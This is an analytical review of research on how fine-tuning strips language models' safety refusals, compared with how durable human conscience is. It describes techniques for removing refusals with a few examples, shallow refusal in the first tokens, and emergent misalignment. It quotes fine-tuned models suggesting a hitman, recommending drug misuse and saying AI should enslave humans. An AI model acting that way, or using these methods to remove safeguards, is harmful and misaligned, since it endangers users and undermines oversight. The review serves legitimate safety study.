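# Fine-tuning away a model's safety behaviour compared with the durability of adult conscience

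## What it means to override a value in a person or a model

Organisations act through people whose consciences they did not form and cannot easily change. Several writers on AI argue that this has always limited what anyone can make a government or a company do, and that the limit may disappear once AI models do the work, because whoever holds a model can retrain it. Two bodies of evidence bear on this argument. Machine-learning researchers have found that a short period of further training can remove a model's refusals, and that training on one narrow task can change its behaviour in general. Psychologists, historians and neurologists have studied how far adults' moral commitments shift with age, in experiments, in police and military training, in captivity and after brain damage.

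Here, "controller" means whoever has authority over a person or a model and wants to change how they behave, such as an employer, a state, a developer or someone who later acquires the model. "Carrier" means whatever holds an organisation's values, which may be its human staff or a trained model.

### The claim under test

In the political version of this argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. This ties the state to human values in two ways. If it does too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, its own forces may overthrow it or stand by while others do. Its soldiers, police and officials can also refuse particular orders. AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not "challenge authority based on personal convictions". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden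 and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply the same reasoning to seizures of power, which have so far needed many cooperating people and might in future need very few. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies it to weapons, arguing that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war and asking whether military AI can allow the same kind of disobedience.

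*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, says that advanced AI could remove a check on power grabs by making the humans who would have to cooperate unnecessary. It asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to genocide, so a human staff can at best slow a controller down. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes leading models as also able to recognise and reject openly unlawful requests under the law of armed conflict, but calls that ability fragile. Any difference between human staff and models should appear when a controller tries to remove their refusal.

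### How a model acquires its behaviour

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces in reply to an input. Training sets these weights in stages, each starting from the result of the previous one. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes the stages for its largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026). In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, a good part of it machine-generated. This stage used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. A middle stage continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Post-training, which turns the result into a working assistant, took 13.3 days. It began with reinforcement learning,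 in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that an automatic checker scores well. It ended with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations.

Models normally learn to refuse requests during post-training. Pretraining does not reward refusal, because a request for a poison recipe is text to continue like any other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a simple way to train refusals by mixing ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, then training the model on the whole set. Citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, it adds that a mix with only about 5 per cent refusal pairs is often enough to produce safe answers to some 95 per cent of harmful prompts.

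Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes little effort and works, but unevenly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models on 200 harmful English prompts and found that each complied with between 0 and 13 per cent of them. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the prompts in English, but with 13.7 per cent after they were translated into other languages.

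The training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared training on plain refusals, on refusals with written reasoning, and on preferences between answers. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all of this in the three models they tested. Easy correction may not be desirable, since an edit that lets a developer repair a refusal may well let the model's next owner remove it.

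Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. The controller needs either the weights themselves, which anyone can download in the case of an open-weight model, or a developer's service that accepts examples from customers and keeps the weights hidden. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure like this:

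$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the finished model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the *m* examples has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the controller wants. The term *p* is the probability that the changed model would give exactly that answer. Its negative logarithm is the penalty, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. The aim of training is to find the change in the weights that minimises the total penalty.

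The formula has no term for the model's earlier behaviour, so that behaviour survives only where the new examples happen not to disturb it. The same formula trains a model to refuse if *a* is a refusal, and to stop refusing if *a* is a compliant answer. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Conscience, values and moral conviction

The vocabulary is less exact for people. Conscience, in the ordinary sense used here, is a person's lasting sense of what they must not do, felt as guilt when they do it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, objects to applying the idea to a model because people reserve the framework of conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't depend on it, because a refusal obstructs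 whoever is in control whether or not any feeling lies behind it.

Psychologists measure personal values, among other things. These are the broad goals that a person treats as guiding principles and ranks by importance. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) summarises the leading theory, by Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten values in a circle. In order, they are self-direction (independence of thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and dominance), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of acts that may harm others or violate expectations), tradition (respect for custom and religion), benevolence (the welfare of people close to one) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which sits next to self-direction.

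Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict, as power does with benevolence. Two axes summarise this arrangement. One runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence, or concern for others.

Everyone holds all ten values to some degree, so a change of values means a change in how important one or more of them is to a person. Researchers usually measure this by asking people. Russo and colleagues give several reasons why adults' values stay fairly stable. People are satisfied with their values, which are close to their picture of an ideal self, and they remember events better when the events fit those values.

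A ranking of values that holds steady for decades does not by itself show a steady readiness to refuse orders, because conformity is one of the ten values ranked. Someone who ranks it first may carry out an immoral order because of their values.

Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, define a moral conviction as an attitude that its holder experiences as a matter of fundamental right and wrong, rather than of preference or convention. For example, one person wants legal marijuana because they enjoy it (a preference), another because most states now allow it (a convention), and a third because they think prohibition is wrong in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is wrong (a moral conviction). Across three studies, with samples of 300 to 364 people in the United States and India, people tended to hold an attitude with more moral conviction when they felt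 it expressed who they were as individuals. Feeling that it expressed their membership of a group did not predict conviction.

Novak and Skitka also describe an earlier experiment on peer pressure. Students gave their views on torturing suspected terrorists at least a day before discussing the subject in a group by computer. Each student spoke last, after everyone else had agreed on a different position. Those with stronger moral convictions about torture conformed less. This supports the idea that conscience limits authority, at least during an hour in a laboratory with pressure from peers rather than employers. But Novak and Skitka note that people with strong convictions are also more likely to accept deception, unfair procedures and even violence for their cause. Staff with firm convictions will therefore be harder to push into wrongdoing, but if they come to believe in it, they will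 sometimes be harder to dissuade.

### Conduct, value and carrier

A controller who meets a refusal can obtain the conduct and leave the value alone, can change the value, or can replace the carrier.

People can act against their values without those values changing. In a famous example, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, many volunteers kept giving what they believed were painful shocks because an experimenter told them to, though they were evidently distressed. Similarly, a cleverly worded prompt can get past a model's refusal training without changing its weights, so the model still refuses when it is next asked plainly.

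Replacing human staff means dismissing people and finding others, which takes time and attracts notice, and the people dismissed keep their consciences and their knowledge of what they refused to do. Replacing a model can mean loading a different file. With a release like *K2-Horizon*, which includes saved copies of the weights from every stage of training, a user can go back to the model as it was before post-training. A developer may also keep different models for different customers. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) claims that Claude's constitution, which tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, does not govern the models that Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. Askell and Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, do say that it covers the general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. If the claim is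 right, the department received a different model, and nobody overrode the values of the public one.

The comparison between adults and models is mainly about changing a value. Both can yield to pressure without their values changing, and software is easier to replace than staff, so neither fact helps much in comparing them. Fine-tuning can blur the line between changing a model and replacing it, because it can produce an altered copy and leave the original file intact. It still seems fair to count this as a change of value, since the copy keeps most of the original's knowledge and skill, much as a retrained officer would.

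### Five questions for every case

1. What access did the controller have? A drill instructor can control a recruit's sleep, company and daily routine but cannot reach the recruit's neurons. The owner of a model's weights can alter every number in it. A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses only the examples and perhaps a setting or two.

2. How much effort did it take, in hours, money, people or training examples? With a workforce much of the effort recurs for every new recruit. With a model the controller pays once and copies the result.

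3. How far did the change spread beyond its target? Askell and Carlsmith report Anthropic's present understanding that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. The human equivalent would be an officer who learns to accept more force on duty and becomes harsher at home as well.

4. How long did it last? Russo and colleagues separate temporary from long-term change in people, because a cue can make a value salient for a while and raise the importance that a person reports for it a few minutes later. Altered weights do not drift back. They last until somebody trains the model again, so for models the useful question is how much survives that.

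5. Could the carrier notice what was happening, and object? Recruits and prisoners usually know that someone is working on them, even if they misjudge the effect. The update to a model's weights contains no step at which the model's agreement counts. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to express strong disagreement and to decline abhorrent work like a conscientious objector, but ask it not to resist legitimate retraining by lying, sabotage or escape. They reason that training is imperfect and may have left bad values in place, which people must be able to correct. A developer that takes this view wants a carrier that refuses bad orders and whose values the developer can still rewrite. That is a sensible thing to want while nobody can verify a model's values, and it concedes a large part of the claim.

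### Why the raw numbers do not compare

Most figures for human stability come from panel studies, which ask the same adults the same questions years apart. Nobody systematically tries to change their answers in between. Most figures for the fragility of models come from experiments in which someone tries hard to change the model, with full knowledge of it and as many attempts as the budget allows. Comparing these figures therefore means comparing people in ordinary life with models under deliberate attack.

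A model's weights stay exactly the same for as long as the file exists, unless someone changes them. No adult is nearly that stable, so the model is more durable by the panel study's measure. The attacker's measure has no human equivalent, because nobody can adjust a person's synapses until ten chosen answers become likely. The closest human evidence comes from institutions that pressure people for months, and from brain injury, which alters brain tissue but not by design.

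Studies of human values use self-reports to find correlations or shifts in average ratings, whereas studies of models report the share of harmful requests that a model answers. A person's ratings can stay the same while their behaviour gets worse, and a model's refusal rate measures its behaviour but not any ranking of goals behind it.

People in a workforce differ, and a few who refuse an order can delay it or make it public even when most of their colleagues comply. Copies of one model, however, share the same weights, so a controller who has found a way to change one copy can install the same change in all the copies it runs.

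## A few training examples that remove a model's refusals

### The experiments of 2023

Qi and colleagues chose one model for each kind of access a controller can have. They trained Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves, and they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Meta and OpenAI had used thousands or even millions of examples to teach these models to refuse.

The test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, including malware, fraud and political campaigning. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored each reply against the policy from 1 (no harm) to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5, so it leaves out replies that gave only partial help. No test request appeared in the harmful training data, so a high rate after that training means the change spread well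 beyond the examples.

There were three kinds of training data. The first was openly harmful examples that paired a forbidden request with an answer that complied. The second was a set of ten hand-written examples that contained nothing harmful and taught the model only to put obedience to its user first. The third was ordinary datasets that developers use to make models more helpful: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with good answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images.

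The table gives the harmfulness rates from Qi and colleagues. Starting rates differ because each data set had its own system prompt. The obedience row shows the highest rate each model reached across several training lengths.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
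| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and ninety more examples raised its rate of harmful answers by only three percentage points. Llama was slightly more resistant, but ten examples still raised its rate to 50 per cent in five updates of its weights. Ten examples cannot have taught either model how to write malware or run a fraud. The models must have learned this in pretraining, and the fine-tuning changed whether they would provide it.

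The obedience result is the most relevant to a controller who wants compliant staff. Before any training, Qi and colleagues gave both models a standing instruction to obey absolutely, and neither model produced any replies that scored 5. After training on ten examples, the same instruction worked on most requests. The instruction stayed in place throughout the test, so the 87.3 per cent measures the combined effect of the training and the instruction.

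The rates rose by 11 to 26 points even with the ordinary data, which was not chosen to remove refusals. With every data set and both models, requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning got through more often than others. Qi and colleagues suggest that refusal training may have covered those subjects less thoroughly, or that something in the pretraining text made the models weaker on them from the start.

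Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of refusal into the training data. Adding a hundred of these to the hundred harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, and adding 500 to the Alpaca data lowered it from 31.8 to 19.7. Neither mixture returned the model to its starting point. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require such a mixture, but someone who holds the weights can leave it out. Screening customers' data also gives only partial protection, because two of the three kinds of data contained little or nothing harmful. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the service may have changed since.

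### Refusal in the first few words

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for why fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened models' refusals. One is forgetting, in which a network trained on new material tends to lose older behaviour that the new material doesn't exercise. The other is the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers train a model to balance the two, and a data set in which every request gets a helpful answer pushes the model only towards helpfulness.

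Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for how quickly the refusals disappeared. Five updates removed half of Llama's refusals, and it could still write fluent, detailed answers, so something about refusal must make it easier to remove than the rest of what the model has learned.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the difference to the opening of the reply. On the same 330 requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The pretrained version of Llama, which had never had refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When they started its replies with a short refusal, the figure fell to as little as 2.1 per cent. For the pretrained version of Google's Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. People who begin by declining a request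 rarely go on to fulfil it, and models learn that pattern from ordinary text, so refusal training has to do little more than make the opening refusal likely.

Safety training seems to have taught the models mainly how to begin an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their pretrained versions gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed mostly in the first few tokens and were similar after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases. This rose to 57.0 per cent when they supplied forty tokens.

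The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write demonstrations do not write replies that start to comply and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one.

A small calculation shows how fragile such an arrangement can be. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99 times in 100. The odds of refusal are 99 to 1, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is

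$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6$$

If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 6, they become −1.4, and the probability of refusal becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.4}} \approx 0.20$$

The model now refuses one request in five. A very large number of weights contribute to the log-odds of refusal, so a slight change in each can add up to a shift of this size.

Suppose instead that the model had ten chances to stop during a reply, and that training had cut the probability of stopping at each one to the same 20 per cent. If the chances were independent, the model would finish a harmful answer about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), compared with 80 per cent if it had only one chance. These figures are invented, and chances within one reply would hardly be independent, but refusal that extends further into a reply should be harder to train away.

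A strong tendency to open with a refusal does little to protect a model from fine-tuning, because the training penalty is greatest where the wanted token is least likely. A model that almost always refuses assigns a compliant opening a probability of about one in a hundred, so training pushes hardest on the opening and much less on the later words, which are already likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Harmful replies rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 after two updates, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six, and the model's probabilities changed most at the start of the reply.

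They also changed the fine-tuning formula to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. After training on harmful examples, 4.6 per cent of the model's replies were harmful, compared with 88.9 per cent without this change. This is good evidence that the opening of a reply matters as much as they think, but the defence works only if the person doing the training chooses to use it.

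Shallow refusal results from common training methods and is not a fixed property of language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that proceeds in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, averaged over three models.

### Harmless data, three years on

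Later work on ordinary data has found both far larger and far smaller losses than the 2023 figures. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same 330 requests. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca raised the share of unsafe replies from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a Chinese model of similar size. Extra refusal training beforehand did not help much. About 10,000 examples of refusal brought both models to zero unsafe replies, but the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rates to 59.6 and 67.5 per cent respectively.

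Carefully selecting harmless training examples reduces the damage to a model's refusals but does not prevent it. A common explanation for the damage is that a few unusual examples push the weights in a direction that conflicts with refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama only on the 100 examples that conflicted least, and more than 52 per cent of its replies were still unsafe.

But their training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after the 100 examples. After 5,000, the score was 28.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Guo and colleagues correctly stress that ability fell much less than refusal, but a developer would be unlikely to want either model.

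The results differ with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. After training on 100 examples with LoRA, Llama gave unsafe replies 2.4 per cent of the time and its knowledge score stayed at 68.2. After 5,000 examples, it gave unsafe replies 44.8 per cent of the time and its knowledge score was 65.3. This result seems the most worrying of the set, because the model kept nearly all its ability and ordinary use would not reveal the loss of refusals.

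In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect from ordinary data. They trained the same Llama model with LoRA on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Its average harmfulness on a different set of 520 requests went from 1.01 to 1.00 on the five-point scale. This agrees well with the small LoRA run by Guo and colleagues, though it seems to conflict with their other results.

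LoRA does not guarantee safety, however. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), using it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a small Gemma model on school mathematics problems still made them substantially less safe, although less so than training on harmful data did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used LoRA to train models on Dolly and found average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.30 for the same Llama model and still 0.22 for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, four times as many.

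The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends on the model as well as the method. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained two models to summarise conversations, the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. When the models were trained on mathematics, neither rate rose above 3.3 per cent. A developer therefore cannot assume that harmless data will leave refusals intact, and has to test the model again after training.

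### When the loss spreads

Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why some harmless data do much more damage than others, based on how the training changes the model's behaviour. Models often refuse innocent requests that merely sound dangerous. Training a model to answer those requests teaches it to comply where it used to refuse, even though every answer is harmless. Whether the model then also answers dangerous requests depends on how far this change generalises.

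In their experiments, the loss of refusals spread beyond the training examples only when two conditions were met. The model had to refuse a large share of the training requests at first, so that it had a lot of refusal to unlearn. The requests also could not share a superficial feature that let the model fit the examples without changing its refusals in general. In one training set that met both conditions, the model at first refused 91 per cent of the requests, and after training it failed to refuse 69 per cent of harmful requests. In a second set, it at first refused 94 per cent, but the requests shared such a feature, and after training it failed to refuse only 5 per cent of harmful requests. A third set had no such feature, but the model at first refused only 33 per cent of the requests, and after training it failed to refuse 11 per cent of harmful requests.

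They ran this comparison only once for each set, so only the large differences can be trusted. To isolate the effect of initial refusals, a separate test paired four versions of the same 100 requests with identical answers. Before training, the model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 per cent of the requests in the four versions. Average harmfulness after training rose with the refusal rate, from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The harmless data with the strongest effect produced a score of 2.82, well below the 4.64 from openly harmful data.

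This explanation fits the difference between data sets reasonably well. Few models refuse to summarise a conversation or solve a sum, so there is little refusal to unlearn on those tasks. It doesn't explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat lost so much from training on the summaries and Gemma didn't, or why 100 plain Alpaca examples did such damage in Guo and colleagues' full training. Forgetting may well explain those results better.

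A developer who finds a model too cautious has good reason to do what Wang and colleagues describe, because excessive refusals annoy customers. The findings suggest that the training set also needs to include refusals of truly harmful requests, or that the developer should at least test afterwards whether the model still refuses them.

### What remains inside the model

Guo and colleagues also looked for traces of refusal in their retrained Llama. A model computes its next token in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which words each layer makes more likely. When the retrained model received a harmful request, the signal for words of refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance had become stronger and appeared earlier.

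Two of the three further results that seem to support them are weaker evidence than they look. Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the retrained one restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusal, but a high figure was to be expected because that state very nearly determines the next word by itself. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut unsafe replies from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one version of the model. However, Qi, Panda and colleagues had shown that this also works on pretrained models that have never had refusal training, so it reveals little about what survived.

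Third, ten examples of refusal were enough to bring unsafe replies back to zero after training on the 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. This could mean that the old refusals were still in the model and only had to be reconnected, or that refusals are easy to teach from scratch. Either way, restoring refusals takes about as little training as removing them, and refusals restored this quickly are presumably no more durable than the original ones.

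If the layer readings are right, the retrained model still represents harmful requests as harmful but answers them anyway. This is closer to a change in conduct than a change in values, and somewhat resembles the behaviour of the volunteers who gave shocks while visibly distressed. But unlike the volunteers, who could return to their usual behaviour after the experiment, the model keeps its altered weights.

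### Models that hear, see and act

Audio models offer a cleaner test of whether recognition survives fine-tuning, because developers usually leave the part that turns sound into numbers unchanged. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, trained three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers. Training on the quarter of the data closest in meaning to harmful requests raised Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful replies from 4.6 to 87.1 per cent. Training on a random quarter raised it to only 5.4 per cent, and training on a random half lowered it to 2.9 per cent.

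Roh and colleagues conclude that the trained models still detect harmful content but no longer refuse it. They think that fine-tuning text models, by contrast, overwrites both detection and refusal. Guo and colleagues' readings from Llama, published some months later, suggest that the difference is smaller than that. Training on the harmless data furthest from harmful content preserved safety, and adding a written safety instruction when the model was in use cut harmful replies almost to zero.

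Testing a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, with written questions alone can miss much of the change caused by fine-tuning. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small Gemma model on harmful data, pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped comments. They measured emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour on unrelated questions, rather than refusals. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 70.7 when the questions came with images and 41.2 when they came as text alone. Both scores use the worst of three replies.

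Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models to act as agents, using harmless demonstrations of tasks such as operating a web browser or running code. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed 22.4 per cent of ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4. Its refusals of harmful web tasks fell from 31.8 to 7.9 per cent, and the share it completed rose from 23.8 to 61.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, trained through a service without access to its weights, refused 19.9 per cent of harmful coding tasks before training and 3.2 per cent after. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell only slightly, from 40.1 to 37.0 per cent.

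Some of the extra harm comes from greater competence rather than lost refusals. Two of the models refused slightly more harmful web tasks after training, yet both completed at least twice as many as before. Before training, they had refused hardly any of these tasks but had often failed at them. Hahm and colleagues describe the whole pattern as misalignment. For these two models on web tasks, "skill without restraint" is mostly a better description, though the distinction may not matter much to the people affected.

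This is even clearer with robots. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a model that controlled a robotic arm and had been trained only on safe tasks. The model completed 46.0 per cent of safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of closely matched dangerous ones, such as mixing incompatible cleaning products. When the researchers deliberately added a few refusals to the training data, it completed 47.4 per cent of the safe tasks and only 0.4 per cent of the dangerous ones.

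Many robot models cannot refuse because they produce only movements. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) compared two families of these models with the language and vision-language models they were built from. In the original models, a simple statistical test on internal activity separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. After robot training, the test did much worse, especially when an instruction only implied the harm. So longer retraining for a new job can weaken a model's recognition of harm, whereas a hundred examples may remove only its refusals.

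### A new owner removes a model's censorship

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who wanted to expose a weakness, but Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, removed a model's refusals and released the result as a product under its own name. The original model was R1, a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released in January 2025. R1 was among the best open models at the time, but it declined or evaded questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors.

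*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, which had contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger R1's censorship. V3 censored 13.4 per cent of them. Part of the gap between the models arises because the prompts were selected for triggering R1's censorship. Even so, such a wide difference between two closely related models suggests that much of the censorship entered late in training, like the safety refusals that Qi and colleagues removed.

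Perplexity retrained R1 and published the new weights. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, the company says it wanted to remove censorship by the Chinese Communist Party. It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to estimate how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity also reports that the model did as well as the original R1 on its own mathematics and reasoning tests.

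The page doesn't give the size of the training data, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics. Qi and colleagues needed ten examples, but their goal was only to make a model comply. Perplexity was attempting something harder, because it wanted accurate answers on disputed history and politics without damaging the model's ability to reason. Its model also had 671 billion weights, almost a hundred times as many as Llama-2-7b-Chat.

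Perplexity ran these tests on its own product and did not report whether the new model still declined dangerous requests, such as those for help with malware. This would have been worth checking, because Wang and colleagues found that compliance can spread when a model is trained to answer questions it used to refuse.

Still, the refusals that Perplexity set out to remove were censorship, and removing them let people get answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the refusals were easy to remove, neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese state could prevent this once the weights were public. A method that made refusals permanent would have preserved these along with refusals to help build weapons, unless its designers had some way to distinguish the two. Perplexity and DeepSeek would presumably have disagreed about how to make that distinction.

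## Training on insecure code that changes a model's behaviour in general

Fine-tuning can do more than remove a model's refusals to harmful requests. It can also produce a model that behaves harmfully when nobody has asked it to. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. A controller who sets out to alter one habit may therefore alter many others, much as adults' values tend to shift together.

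### The original experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the answer was code with a security vulnerability and no comment or warning. Unsurprisingly, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new tasks, whereas the original GPT-4o rarely did.

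The fine-tuned model gave surprising answers to eight open questions that had nothing to do with programming. It suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, advised a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for something that would make them woozy, and said that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts. Another model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how harmless and well-meant it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time and the original never did. The rate was about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a later and more capable model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

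Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight questions after the fact because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, GPT-4o misbehaved 6 per cent of the time. That is the fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaves, though it is still a large increase from a rate at or near zero for training on insecure code to cause.

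Betley and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models were more likely than the controls to deceive, and that they did worse on tests of making ethical choices in social situations and not repeating common falsehoods.

### Secure code, requested code and lost refusals

Betley and colleagues used three comparisons to narrow down the cause. They trained one set of models in the same way on secure code. They trained a second set on the same insecure code, but with a user who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. They trained a third set to stop refusing harmful requests. None of these models showed anything like the broad misbehaviour.

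The secure-code models did not show the effect, so further training on code does not by itself cause it. The models trained on requested insecure code did not show it either, although their training answers contained the same vulnerabilities as the original data and only the user's message differed. The vulnerable code alone therefore cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the training data implies, since secretly putting a security hole in a stranger's program is malicious, while writing one for a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

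A made-up calculation shows how a request could make such a difference. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant whose words it is producing is malicious. Suppose too that a malicious programmer would hide a vulnerability 80 per cent of the time, and an honest one would leave one in by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds by 16, and after three of them the odds are

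$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\left(\frac{0.80}{0.05}\right)^{3}\approx 4.1$$

which is a probability of about 80 per cent. If the user has asked for vulnerable code, both kinds of programmer would supply it. The ratio is then 1, and the odds stay where they were however many examples follow. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this sum, and it used thousands of examples, not three. But Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treats something like it as one of two main explanations. On this view the training data are evidence about who is writing, and the model uses its estimate of the writer everywhere. The rival view is that training on one task simply disturbs weights that also govern unrelated behaviour.

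Losing refusals and acquiring bad dispositions are separate changes. The models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not volunteer harm. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests while giving dangerous answers to innocent ones, so many of them would pass a test that counts refusals.

A controller who wants obedient models would much rather remove their refusals than cause emergent misalignment. A model without refusals does what its owner asks, good or bad. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour of a model with emergent misalignment as diffuse and without a goal, so the model may give bad advice to its owner as easily as to anyone else. The requested-code result suggests that a controller could train a model for one harmful task without making it unreliable at everything else, by including a respectable reason for the task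 in the training data. The risk of unreliability may therefore give little protection against such a controller.

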